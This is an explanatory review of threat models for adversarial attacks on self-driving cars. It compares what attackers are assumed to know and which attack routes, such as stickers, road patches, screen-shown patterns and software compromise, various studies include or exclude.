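# Threat models for adversarial attacks on autonomous vehicles: what the attacker is assumed to know and which attacks are left out

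## What a threat model says about an attack on a self-driving car

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and of which attacks a study leaves out. Security researchers write one before they test a system, because the results are hard to interpret without it. Suppose a team reports that a printed pattern made a car drive through a stop sign. The risk looks quite different depending on whether the team built the pattern using a full copy of the car's software or by guessing what the car was running.

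A threat model for a self-driving car has a lot to cover because the car carries cameras, laser scanners and radios, runs learned models alongside ordinary software, and drives on streets that anyone can alter. Much of the research on fooling the car's perception assumes an attacker who knows the driving model well but can change only what the car sees, though some researchers assume almost the reverse.

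### From a camera frame to the brakes

A driverless car approaches a stop sign. Its front camera sends the driving computer a frame as a grid of colour values. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences for the AI components of driving systems, divides most of the work that follows into perception, localization, prediction and planning. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the scene. A detector marks the sign and labels it, and a tracker links that detection to the ones in earlier frames. Localization works out where the car is. Prediction estimates where surrounding road users will be a moment later and how fast they will be moving. Planning picks a trajectory, here one that ends at the stop line. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists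 control as a further module, which carries out the trajectory by commanding the brakes, throttle and steering. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (Qayyum, Usama and colleagues, 2019) describes the CAN bus, an internal network over which the sensors share their readings with onboard devices.

An end-to-end design replaces most of that modular chain with one learned model. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the model takes in the camera image, navigation hints such as a GPS target point, and the car's own speed and position. It outputs waypoints, the positions that the car should pass through next. A PID controller, a conventional feedback rule that keeps correcting the gap between where the car is and where it should be, converts the waypoints into steering and acceleration. Such a model need not output anything that corresponds to "stop sign".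 If it has learned to stop at one, this is visible only in the waypoints, which crowd together in front of the car.

Shen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that industry-grade systems mostly used the modular design and that end-to-end models served only for demonstration. That is now out of date, since Sun and colleagues treat learned models that turn camera observations into driving decisions as central to many current systems.

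Even in these systems, the model usually doesn't control the wheels directly. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, examined open-source driving agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition held in a driving simulator. Two of the agents, NEAT and TCP, have a rule that overrides the model when its predicted waypoints point too far away from the next GPS target. The agent then steers towards the target instead.

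### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input carefully altered to make a learned model get it wrong. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the first ones against learned classifiers to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter and still leave it readable. Adversarial examples drew wide attention only in 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues fooled deep networks for object recognition by making imperceptible changes to images. Self-driving cars use the same general kind of network to find signs and pedestrians.

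Making an adversarial example is a search problem. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a conference paper of 2013 that carries a later date online, set it out for programs that detect malicious PDF files. The detector gives each input x a score g(x), and a high score means "malicious". The attacker starts from a malicious file x₀ and looks for a version of it that solves:

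minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ D

Here d measures how far the altered file is from the original, and D is the largest alteration the attacker can make. For an attack on a stop sign on the road, g becomes the detector's confidence that a stop sign is present, and x₀ becomes the view of the clean sign. The limit is often different too, because someone with a printer can make a pattern as garish as they like, provided it fits on the available surface. That kind of search produces an adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern optimised to make a model err.

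Shen and colleagues describe two gaps between solving the search problem and attacking a car. The first is between the physical scene and the camera image. The attacker can put up a sticker but cannot directly change the pixel values, so the pattern has to work across changes of distance, angle and light. The second is between the model's error and the car's behaviour. A detector that misses a sign at long range may detect it closer up, and a tracker may retain the sign through several frames in which the detector lost it. Researchers therefore distinguish component-level results, measured on one model's output, from system-level results, measured on how the whole vehicle drives. In the taxonomy by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, a misdetected sign is a model-level result, while a car that ignores the sign has its own system-level category, "sign ignorance".

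### Goal, knowledge, capability and exclusions

Machine learning adopted the practice of stating assumptions about the attacker from computer security. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) classified attacks along three axes, using a network intrusion detector as their running example. The first, influence, separates attacks that corrupt the training data from attacks that only probe or study the learner. The second, specificity, ranges from attacks on one particular input to attacks that succeed by causing any error. The third, security violation, separates attacks that let something harmful through (integrity) from attacks that cause so many errors that the system becomes useless (availability). None of the axes covers what the attacker knows. Barreno and colleagues assumed, as standard security practice, that the attacker knows which learning algorithm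 is in use.

Driving researchers now describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, three headings that come from Biggio and colleagues. Each fixes one part of the search problem above. The goal determines what the attacker minimises, the capability determines the constraint, and the knowledge determines whether the attacker can compute g. An attacker who cannot compute g has to estimate it using a surrogate model, which the attacker holds and uses in place of the victim's. Success then depends on transfer, meaning that an attack built on the surrogate also works on the real target.

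The formula searches only over changes to the input x, so it leaves out an attacker who rewrites the model's output or sends the brakes a false command. No symbol in the formula represents these exclusions, which may be partly why they get less discussion. A threat model therefore has to state them in words.

Wong and colleagues give a fairly complete threat model. Their attacker wants the car either to stop or to leave its lane. The attacker has the parameters of the model that processes the camera images, perhaps because the car uses an open-source model whose weights anyone can download, but has no access to the other sensor inputs, the controller or the override rules. The attacker can print one patch and fix it to a surface in a public place, such as the road, a sign or a building, but cannot change it afterwards. The threat model excludes attacks that alter the GPS or laser-scanner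 readings or change the agent's model, code or configuration.

That paper also assumes that no human takes part in the driving, so the patch may be as conspicuous as the attacker likes. This assumption would not hold for every car on sale. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and at Level 2, where Shen and colleagues place Tesla's Autopilot, the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. An attacker who wants such a car to run a stop sign has to fool the model and also keep the driver from intervening.

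The attacker's goal also needs more than a single phrase of description. Biggio and Roli separate an attacker who needs one specific error, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit, from an attacker who will take any error. For a self-driving car, the goal can also be defined by its effect on either the model or the car. Shen and colleagues mostly describe goals by their effect on driving: safety hazards, traffic-rule violations (in which they include hidden stop signs) and degraded mobility, such as a car stopped for an obstacle that does not exist.

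### White-box, gray-box and black-box

Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the target's internals, gray-box if the knowledge is partial and black-box if there is none. Biggio and Roli define these labels more precisely using four things an attacker might know about a learned model: the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters (the weights, in a neural network). Their white-box attacker knows all four. The gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, and collects similar data to train a surrogate model. The black-box attacker knows none of the four exactly but may be able to query the model and see its outputs.

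Biggio and Roli doubt that a black-box attacker ever knows nothing about the target. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that it takes in pixels and knows what it is for, and so has a fair idea of what data it was trained on. Likewise, an attacker needs no inside information to know that a self-driving car has to respond to stop signs.

These definitions suit a single classifier. With a car, "the target" can mean the model or the whole driving system, so the same label can mean different things. Shen and colleagues define the labels for the system. Their white-box attacker knows the design and implementation of the attacked components and the relevant sensor parameters, and their gray-box attacker lacks some of this, in practice always the model's weights. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues label every attack twice, once for the model and once for the system, and report that the usual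 pairing is a white-box model inside a black-box system. Under their definitions, the attacker in Wong and colleagues' study is white-box towards the model and arguably gray-box towards the system, because an attacker who knows some but not all of the components counts as gray-box.

Sun and colleagues use "graybox" for an attacker who has the architecture and weights of the victim's driving model, or of a representative model that behaves similarly, but cannot see the model's live outputs or the planned route. Shen's gray-box attacker always lacks the knowledge of the model that Sun's normally has. Sun and colleagues also describe an "informed adversary", who can infer key properties of the driving system from the car's make and model and from public information. The term is useful but is not a standard category, and the claim that an attacker who knows a car's make also has its model's weights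 needs separate evidence.

Papers also disagree on what "black-box" means. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues assume that a black-box attacker at the model level can see the model's inputs and outputs. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on end-to-end driving, allows the attacker no queries to the target but does allow preparation on surrogate models. The difference matters in traffic, where a roadside attacker sees whether the car brakes and gets few chances to try again.

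Because the terms are used so loosely, a reader learns little from a label alone. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues had at least two people classify each of the 21 papers in their taxonomy, and the attacker's knowledge was among the categories on which they at first disagreed most. Some papers had no explicit threat model, so the reviewers had to infer it from the description of the attack.

### Classes of attack route

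How an attacker reaches the car is separate from what the attacker knows. Shen and colleagues distinguish attacks on the physical layer, which tamper with sensor inputs by physical means, from attacks on the cyber layer, which need internal access to the driving system, its computers or the environment in which engineers develop it. They divide physical-layer attacks into physical-world attacks, which change the texture, shape or position of objects in the scene, and sensor attacks, which exploit the way a sensor works. Sensor attacks include false laser returns, false satellite signals and sound that disturbs a camera's stabiliser. Cyber-layer attacks include malware, compromised software modules and backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker plants in a model during training.

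Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues classify attacks differently. An outside attack manipulates the environment or interferes with the sensors. An inside attack either alters the model's input directly while the car is driving (at inference time), for instance through malware, or corrupts the data from which the model learns (at training time). They regard outside attacks as the easiest to mount and inside attacks as the hardest. They base this ranking on the permissions each attack needs, not on records of real attackers. They add that although changing the environment may look easy, most of the attacks they reviewed also depend on white-box access to the model.

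Small differences in method can change an attack's category. Shen and colleagues classify a pattern projected onto an object as a physical-world attack, but they count a beam aimed into the lens or a translucent sticker placed on the camera as a sensor attack. Perturbations that a researcher adds directly to the image file are harder to classify. *AD²* puts these "digital" attacks in a class of their own. Shen and colleagues leave out papers that assume such attacks without showing how they could happen in a driving system. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues classify them as inside attacks, because the attacker needs access to the car's software.

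Attacks can also be classified by whether they target perception, a distinction independent of both schemes. A perception-level attack causes the learned model to represent the scene incorrectly, without altering the vehicle's software or wiring. Many physical-world attacks are perception-level, but some are not. In *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), the attacker leaves ordinary objects such as cardboard boxes or parked bicycles near the road. The car can detect these objects correctly, but its planning software is overly cautious around them even though they are harmless.

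### Five ways past a stop sign

Threat models can be compared using one example, a car that fails to stop at a stop sign. An attacker can cause this failure in at least five ways.

| Route | Class of attack | What goes wrong first | What the threat model has to allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern placed on the sign | Physical-world and perception-level | The model misreads the sign | Changing the surface of a sign |
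| Removal of the sign | Physical-world; tampering with a traffic sign | Nothing inside the car | Changing the roadside, and a goal that concerns the car's behaviour |
| Light shone into the camera | Sensor spoofing | The image no longer matches the scene | Sending signals to a sensor |
| A device on the diagnostic port | Wired access | False or missing messages on the internal network | Getting into the vehicle and connecting hardware |
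| Remote compromise of the driving computer | Software exploit | Code or data inside the driving software | Reaching the computer over a network and altering what it runs |

Whether removing a stop sign counts as an attack depends on the attacker's goal in the threat model. If the goal is to make the car's perception model err, removal doesn't count, because a model that reports no stop sign is then correct. If the goal is to make the car cross the junction without stopping, removal counts and requires no knowledge of machine learning, although a car with a map of stop signs might stop anyway. The term "infrastructure tampering" doesn't distinguish removal from adversarial stickers, because putting a pattern on a sign is also tampering with it. If a study excludes sign tampering but tests stickers on signs, it needs to define which alterations are excluded.

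Whether a threat model covers the other attacks depends on what it assumes the attacker can do. A threat model that allows only printed patterns excludes shining light into the camera, although both attacks may cause the car's model to make the same mistake. If a study assumes that the attacker has no physical access to the vehicle, it excludes attacks through the diagnostic port, the socket where mechanics plug in their test equipment. It excludes the remote route if it assumes that the attacker cannot change code or data.

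Wong and colleagues' threat model would include at most the first route. Their attacker can put a patch on a sign but cannot touch the software, and even the patch fits only in part, because the attacker's stated goals are to stop the car or push it out of its lane, not to make it run a stop sign. In *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles*, Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) make nearly the opposite choice. They study Autoware, an open-source driving system, and their attacker works through software, for example by feeding a false sensor stream into a perception module, or by taking over one module and sending plausible but harmful messages to the next. They exclude everything that requires physical access to the vehicle, its sensors or its surroundings, and they name adversarial perturbations and roadside infrastructure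 among the exclusions. Of the five routes, only the remote compromise remains, so the two papers could both report accurate results about stop signs without having any attack in common.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) assumes that the attacker has already broken in and examines how much damage follows. It does not cover how the attacker got in. The attacker can alter the data that flows between sensors, models and controls but has no physical access to the hardware, which rules out attacks through the diagnostic port. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) allows physical, remote or privileged access, but does not give one attacker all three at once, and it judges each attack by the access it needs. This threat model can include most of the five routes, but it describes any single attacker in less detail.

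The post-compromise study also shows that the parts of a threat model depend on one another. Its attacker has white-box knowledge of the perception model, and the paper lists the break-in itself as one way to get it. But an intruder who can already change the commands that reach the brakes has little need to fool the model. Of the five routes, knowledge of the model matters most for the pattern on the sign, because someone has to design the pattern to fool a model.

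## The case for assuming that the attacker knows the model

Most researchers who design patterns to fool a car's model have assumed that the attacker knows nearly everything about that model. Supporters of this assumption consider it cautious, though to readers outside security it can look like a way of making the attack easy. Part of their argument comes from cryptography and would apply to any learned model. The rest relies on the fact that anyone can buy or rent the kind of car they want to attack.

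### Security without a secret design

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system, as long as the key stays secret. An army can replace a key much faster than it can replace the whole system. Security engineers have since applied Kerckhoffs's principle well beyond ciphers.

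*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the principle to defences against adversarial examples. It advises anyone who proposes a defence to assume that the attacker knows how it works, and to test it with adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around that particular defence. The defender may keep some things secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh each time the model runs, but not a trained network, because its owner cannot replace it without retraining and attackers can sometimes reconstruct a model from its outputs.

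A leak is arguably worse for a car maker than for the owner of a cipher, because cars of the same model and software version presumably carry the same weights, so one leak would expose all of them until the next update.

In driving research, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues similarly warn practitioners not to assume that hiding information about a car's system makes it more secure, since nearly all the attacks they reviewed worked without that information. This is limited support for Kerckhoffs's principle, because most of those attackers still had full knowledge of the model. The finding suggests that hiding the rest of the system gives little protection, but it doesn't show how much hiding the weights would help.

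### Capability, knowledge and the worst case

The worst-case argument is easiest to follow once the earlier search problem covers many viewing conditions instead of a single image. The attacker then tries to make the average loss small:

minimise over δ in S: E_t [ L( f(v(δ, t)), y* ) ]

Here δ is the change the attacker makes to the scene, and S is the set of changes the attacker can make. A viewing condition t is a combination of distance, angle, light and so on, and v(δ, t) is the camera image of the altered scene under that condition. The victim's model is f, and y* is the output the attacker wants, such as "no stop sign here" or a path that bends to the left. The loss L measures how far the model's output is from y*, and E_t averages that loss over the viewing conditions.

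The attacker's capability determines S, the set of attacks the threat model allows. If the attacker can only print a poster of a certain size, S contains every poster of that size and excludes everything else, including taking the road sign down, however well that might work.

An attacker who has the weights of the model f can compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change to each part of the pattern would raise or lower the loss. The attacker can then use the gradient to improve the pattern step by step. An attacker without the weights has to take the gradient from a surrogate model. Wang (2024), in *Novel Vulnerability Discoveries, Measurements, and Attack Designs for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, generated attacks this way for tests on commercial sign-recognition systems, using surrogate models of two common detector designs. In intermediate cases, the attacker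 lacks the weights but can see the model's confidence scores for its outputs. Shen and colleagues list eight attacks that need such scores.

The car responds to a given pattern in the same way whether the attacker found it by luck or computed it from the model's weights, so the informed attacker can serve as a bound. Suppose J* is the smallest average loss that any change in S can achieve on the real model. Then every attacker limited to S gets a loss of at least J*, whatever they know. A defender who could show that the car still stops at the sign when the loss is J* would not need to guess what attackers know now or might learn later.

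In practice nobody computes J*. Gradient methods usually find a good pattern, but they don't guarantee that it is the best one. An attack that succeeds with full knowledge therefore shows that a weakness exists, while one that fails may only mean that the researchers searched badly. The bound also holds only for the chosen S, and it concerns how much harm an attempt could do, not how likely anyone is to make one. These limits are mostly acceptable for a car maker deciding whether a defence is good enough, but they are a bigger problem for someone claiming that strangers who print adversarial patterns threaten today's cars.

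Assuming that the attacker knows the model is most useful for judging defences, but researchers have been slow to adopt the practice. Shen and colleagues found that only three of the eight defence papers in their survey included any adaptive test, meaning a test against attacks designed to defeat that particular defence. One of the three tested a defence that checks whether an object's laser returns are consistent with the way solid objects block the laser from reaching whatever is behind them. The researchers designed attacks against that assumption and reported that these failed to break the defence. That result is stronger evidence than a good score against older attacks, which were designed without knowledge of the check.

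### Buying the same car

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, make the argument that is specific to cars. They studied automated lane centring, a Level 2 feature that steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. Their attacker puts a patch patterned to look like dirt on the road to make the car leave its lane. Because the driver is supposed to be watching, the attack counts as successful only if it moves the car sideways by 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road in less than 2.5 seconds, which they give as the average time a driver takes to react to a hazard.

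Sato and colleagues assume that the attacker can get a copy of the victim's lane-centring system and learn its full implementation. The attacker could buy or rent the same model of car and reverse engineer the system, which they say researchers at Tencent had already shown to be possible with Tesla's Autopilot. They add that some production systems are open source and need no reverse engineering. They also assume that, before the attack, the attacker can drive the same model of car along the target road with lane centring on and record its camera footage.

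The attacker also has a motion model of the car, a set of equations that predicts how the car moves when it steers. Sato and colleagues consider this realistic because the most widely used motion model needs only figures such as the wheelbase and steering ratio, which are in the published specifications. They also assume that the victim drives at the speed limit.

The attacker needs all this because fooling the lane detector once barely moves the car. In the production system tested, the steering angle can change by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds, or 1.25 degrees before the next camera frame arrives. At 45 miles per hour, fooling the detector on one frame therefore moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres. The patch has to fool the detector on many frames in a row, and each success turns the car slightly, which changes what the camera sees next. The viewing conditions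 in the formula therefore depend on the pattern. An attacker who knew the lane detector perfectly but didn't know how the car responds to steering could not work out which views to prepare for.

Full knowledge of the model doesn't always give the attacker a usable gradient. The lane detector outputs the shape of the lane lines, and a separate controller turns that shape into steering commands. Gradients generally cannot pass through the controller. Sato and colleagues therefore used a loss that rewards bending the detected lane, which they could compute from the lane detector, instead of optimising the steering angle directly.

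Their attacker has much narrower capabilities. The patch may contain only shades of grey, must stay darker than the painted lane lines, and must reproduce any line it covers unchanged. These limits keep the patch inconspicuous and make S smaller. The attack still succeeded in at least 97.5% of cases across 80 scenarios taken from real driving recordings, and took at most 0.903 seconds on average.

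The victim in those tests was the lane-centring system in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance package, so the researchers could get the complete knowledge that their threat model allows without taking a car apart. Their results are good evidence of what an informed attacker can do to such a system. The success rates have no bearing on whether an attacker could learn as much about a closed system by reverse engineering it.

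Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, assume much the same attacker to build a defence. Their attacker can learn how the victim's system works and can drive the same model of car to collect data, but cannot hack in through software interfaces or modify the victim's car. They found that OpenPilot's confidence in its lane detection dropped sharply as the car approached a dirty-road patch and stayed fairly steady otherwise. When confidence falls below a threshold, their version of the system switches to more conservative perception, planning and control. They report that this reduced the car's sideways deviation under attack by 55% to 90% compared with the original OpenPilot.

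Kerckhoffs's principle is a reason to be careful with that figure. An attacker who can learn how the victim's system works can also learn about the confidence threshold, and could search for a pattern that misleads the lane detector without lowering its confidence. Such a pattern may not exist, since the two aims may conflict. But the dirty-road patch comes from earlier work on systems without this check, so a good result against it doesn't rule one out.

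### JackZebra: an informed attacker in full

Sun and colleagues give an informed attacker a more ambitious goal. In their JackZebra attack, the attacker drives in front of a self-driving car and shows it patterns on a screen mounted on the back of the attacker's vehicle. The aim is to lead the car off its route and to a destination the attacker has chosen, while it keeps driving normally, so that a passenger who doesn't know the city may not notice.

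The paper's "informed adversary" is a graybox attacker who has the driving model's weights but not its live outputs or the planned route. A second, blackbox attacker has none of the three.

The table is unusually explicit, but a note to it asserts without argument that an attacker can obtain the weights by knowing the car's make and model. The graybox setting covers both kinds of attacker that the optimisation problem separates, those who have f and those who have only a similar model and so depend on the attack transferring to f.

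The attacker uses the weights before setting out. Working from driving scenes collected in the target town, JackZebra optimises one patch for each of five steering directions, from 18 degrees left to 18 degrees right. It replaces the average over viewing conditions with a stricter test:

minimise over δ, maximise over b and s: L( f(scene with patch δ and background change b, signals + s), y* )

For each patch, the procedure searches for small changes to the background (b) and to other inputs, such as GPS (s), that make the patch least effective. It then adjusts the patch to work better under those changes. On the road, the attacker cannot control the victim's GPS or the weather. The changes b and s are used only when preparing the patch, and S is still limited to what the screen can show.

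The attacker doesn't need the model during the attack, because watching the victim's car makes up for not seeing the model's live outputs. A rear-facing camera on the attacker's vehicle tracks the victim's position and heading, and JackZebra shows the patch whose steering effect is closest to the correction needed.

Sun and colleagues tested the attack in the CARLA simulator on two driving agents. SimLingo is a vision-language-action model, which combines camera images with language and outputs driving decisions, and TCP is a smaller model that predicts a trajectory from camera images. The researchers paired each of 13 ordinary routes with three alternatives that passed through one, two or three intersections, always turning differently from the original. A hijack succeeded if the car came within a few metres of the attacker's destination before time ran out. Against each agent, the attack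 succeeded on 34 of the 39 alternative routes.

Fewer hijacks succeeded on longer routes. Across the two agents, 25 of 26 succeeded on routes with one intersection and 20 of 26 on routes with three. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the environment, including crashes of the simulation software, red lights that disrupted the attacker's position in front of the victim, and roads too narrow for the two vehicles.

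The patches were less precise than these totals suggest. After JackZebra switched to a new patch, the victim's steering changed in the intended direction only about 73% of the time for SimLingo and 78% for TCP. Much of the attack's reliability probably comes from the feedback loop, which lets the attacker detect a failed correction and try again. If so, an attacker who can keep watching the victim may need a less exact copy of the model than one who must leave a fixed patch on the road.

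The paper also tests a defence, a filter that smooths the parts of an image where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they often do in adversarial patches. On 14 routes with one intersection, the filter reduced successful hijacks of TCP from 13 to 9. In four of the five failures, the victim had completed 98% to 99% of the attacker's route before drifting off it. The attack configuration was the same with and without the filter, so the attacker knew the model but did not adjust for the defence. By the standard that Carlini and colleagues recommend, nine successes is a minimum for what a fully informed attacker could achieve.

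To test transfer, Sun and colleagues optimised patches on one version of TCP and used them against two others. The scenario was a manufacturer that updates its software after the attacker has obtained a copy. The versions share the same type of image-processing network but differ in some internal dimensions and in the layers that output actions. One of the targets had also received extra training. The first target followed the attacker's path to the end on all four routes. The second did so on two routes and covered 89% and 79% of the path on the others. The paper's text reports 100% compliance, which is true only of the first target.

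These results support the claim that an attack can survive a moderate update, at least on four routes. They are much weaker evidence that an attacker who knows only the make of a car could succeed with an unrelated model, because the experiment uses only models from the TCP family. The 34 successes against each agent don't strengthen that evidence, since Sun and colleagues treat transfer as a separate setting and compare it with the results for an attacker who knows the weights.

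The victim in the physical test was a Donkey Car, a small hobbyist robot car that sent its camera images over Wi-Fi to a server running TCP. The attacker's vehicle showed a fixed sequence of patches on a phone while the victim had instructions to drive straight. The test used two indoor settings. In the first, the victim's steering angle averaged 1.4 degrees to the right without a patch, 20.5 degrees to the left with the "left" patch and 13.1 degrees to the right with the "right" patch. With the "straight" patch, it still averaged 5.3 degrees to the left. In the second setting, the "right" patch turned the steering 10 degrees to the right, and the "straight" patch brought it back to almost zero.

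So the patches can steer a real camera-driven vehicle when shown on a real screen. The test left out the harder part of the simulated attack, which was leading the vehicle through a street network to a chosen destination. Neither experiment used a production car.

### The same knowledge under different labels

JackZebra's graybox attacker knows too much about the model to count as gray-box in Shen and colleagues' scheme, but too little about the system to count as white-box. Many machine-learning researchers would call the attack white-box because they usually base these labels only on knowledge of the model.

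Even "white-box towards the model" can mean different things. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define it as full access to the code that created the model and to the data used to train and test it. Unlike Biggio and Roli, they don't mention the weights. An attacker with only the code and data could train a close copy, but it would be a surrogate model.

Two surveys sometimes label the same paper differently. In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021) misled the lane detection of a Tesla Model S with small markings on the road. Shen and colleagues classify this attack as gray-box because it needs the model's confidence scores. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues classify it as black-box with respect to the model because their definition allows a black-box attacker to see a model's inputs and outputs. The surveys may well agree about what the attacker knew, but their definitions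 differ on whether seeing the outputs counts as partial knowledge.

The second survey gives some idea of how hard this classification is. Its reviewers filled in 228 cells of a shared spreadsheet. They had major disagreements over about 20 cells, usually about which category applied, and minor ones about wording over about 80 more. These figures cover all the categories. The attacker's knowledge was at first the most disputed category, possibly because it was hard to settle on a single interpretation of it.

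These problems limit what counts of knowledge assumptions can show. In 2022 Shen and colleagues classified 66.7% of the attacks in their survey as white-box (36 of 54), 24.1% as gray-box (13) and 9.3% as black-box (5). The 54 attacks come from 48 papers, some of which attack several components. Since the survey mainly covers papers from 2017 to 2021, its figures are best read as a record of a period when the field was new and researchers usually started by assuming full knowledge. Shen and colleagues already saw a move towards less knowledgeable attackers in the later papers.

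The field also relied on known models more than the small share of black-box attacks suggests. For some of those attacks, researchers optimised against a local model that they could inspect completely, then transferred the result to the target. These attacks are black-box only with respect to the target, and the optimisation is the same as in a white-box attack.

The number of studies that assume an informed attacker doesn't show that the assumption is right, because researchers may have chosen it for convenience. An open-source model is easier to work with than a sealed computer in a car, and an attack that uses the real gradient is more likely to succeed and so to be publishable. The better reasons for the assumption are that it gives a worst-case bound and that a mass-produced model is hard to keep secret. Whether those reasons apply to a particular study depends on exactly what its attacker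 has, which the table below lists for five studies without using the labels.

| Study | What the attacker has | What the attacker lacks | Where the knowledge comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues | Full knowledge of the lane-centring system, a motion model of the car, and camera frames from the target road | No stated gap in knowledge of the system | The same model of car, bought or rented and then reverse engineered, or open-source software; published specifications |
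| Jiao and colleagues | Knowledge of the driver-assistance system, and data from driving the same model of car | No stated gap in knowledge of the system | Reverse engineering of the same model of car |
| Sun and colleagues, main setting | The driving model's weights, or a model that behaves similarly | Live outputs and the planned route | The car's make and model, and public information |
| Sun and colleagues, transfer setting | A related model on which to optimise the patches | The victim's weights, live outputs and planned route | An earlier or different version of the model |
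| Wong and colleagues | The parameters of the model that processes camera images | Other sensor inputs, the controller and the override rules | Possibly open-source weights |
| Wang, tests on commercial sign recognition | Surrogate models of two common detector designs | The commercial system's own model | Models that the researchers hold themselves |

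## The case for assuming that the attacker knows little

Most people who might want to interfere with a self-driving car have never seen its model's weights and wouldn't know how to use them. Some researchers therefore think the field has spent too much effort on a kind of attacker who is very rare, and too little on people who guess, reuse an existing attack or break something. Their argument holds even if car makers don't keep their models secret, because an attacker who could get the weights would have little reason to use them if an easier method had the same result.

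### What published attacks require

*Crash Course* (Marchiori, Brighente and Conti, 2024) reviews 14 papers on evasion attacks, which alter the input to an already trained model. All 14 attacked driving systems or tested their methods on driving tasks. The review identifies four things that such attacks commonly require.

| Requirement | Why an attack needs it | Why it may be hard to meet |
|---|---|---|
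| Model parameters | Gradient methods use them to compute the alteration | Manufacturers rarely give outsiders full access to a model |
| Model output | Methods without gradients query the model repeatedly | The attacker would need a copy of the vehicle's recognition model |
| Direct input | Faint noise computed for one image is hard to put on a real sign | The attacker would have to change camera images inside the car, which takes control of its internal network |
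| Physical implementation | A patch has to be on a real object | The attacker has to know the victim's road and place the patch carefully |

The first two requirements concern knowledge, and the other two concern capability. Not every attack has all four. JackZebra, for example, needs the model's parameters (or a similar model) and a screen on the road, but it doesn't need access to the victim's live outputs or camera feed.

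According to Marchiori and colleagues, a realistic attacker doesn't know the details of the model's architecture or the full training data, and can't easily tamper with sensor readings while the car is driving. The attacker also can't control the weather and traffic, so an attack that works in one setting may fail in another. That last limit applies equally to an attacker who has the model's weights, which is why Sato and colleagues optimised their road patch over many views.

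An attacker without the victim's model could build the attack on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers. Marchiori and colleagues consider this a poor substitute, citing earlier work in which simple changes to the input, made without gradients, often did better than transferred attacks.

*Crash Course* is a work in progress with no experiments of its own, and it bases its realistic attacker on general reasoning about how companies guard their models. It doesn't consider attackers who buy the same car and take it apart, or attackers whose target runs open-source software. The four requirements also reflect what researchers have used so far, and a new attack might need less.

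### Knocking the sign over

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked why anyone would use machine learning to attack a stop sign. They mainly criticised research on defences against image changes that stay within a fixed, usually small limit. They found this restriction in well over fifty papers, but could not find a real product or service for which an attacker would have to keep the changed image indistinguishable from the original. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also finds it unclear how the standard threat model applies to vision models in use.

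Someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can deface it as much as they like. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could cover the sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down works in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. A subtle pattern takes skill to make and may not transfer to the car's model. Even the conspicuous stickers that other researchers had tested on stop signs take more effort than covering the sign with a bag.

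Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack signs they should have. Designers of self-driving cars therefore have to deal with missing signs whether or not there is an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that making a sign classifier resist tiny perturbations would improve it if it became worse at reading ordinary signs.

This argument is strong if the attacker wants traffic to run one stop sign, doesn't care who else is affected and needs the attack to last only briefly. It may be even stronger for a Level 2 car, because a missing sign can fool the driver as well as the model, whereas a patterned sign may fool only the model. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about a checkpoint with face recognition and a human guard, where an intruder would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which fools both, to patterned glasses that fool only the software.

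The argument is weaker if the attacker wants to affect only self-driving cars, perhaps to discredit the company that runs them. A missing stop sign endangers everyone at the junction, and somebody is likely to report it. A pattern that people take for dirt or graffiti could stay up for weeks, and a crash there might look like the car's fault. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can offer deniability and longer use, but they treat these as advantages rather than requirements, because an attacker who cannot have them may still try something cruder. That seems right for most vandals, but not for an attacker whose plan depends on nobody noticing.

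JackZebra's screen has only a limited advantage in timing. It can show a pattern to one chosen car and then go blank, while a fallen sign affects every car until someone puts it back. But a person standing beside the sign could also cover it for a few seconds, so the screen is better only if the attacker has to keep moving with the victim or avoid being seen at the junction.

Some goals have no obvious simpler attack. Sato and colleagues' attacker wants to move a car out of its lane before the driver can react, and removing a sign would not do that. A fake road closure could divert a car from one street, but leading it through three intersections to a chosen address would probably take several closures. The comparison with a simpler attack therefore has to be made separately for each goal, and the simpler attack does very well in the case of the stop sign.

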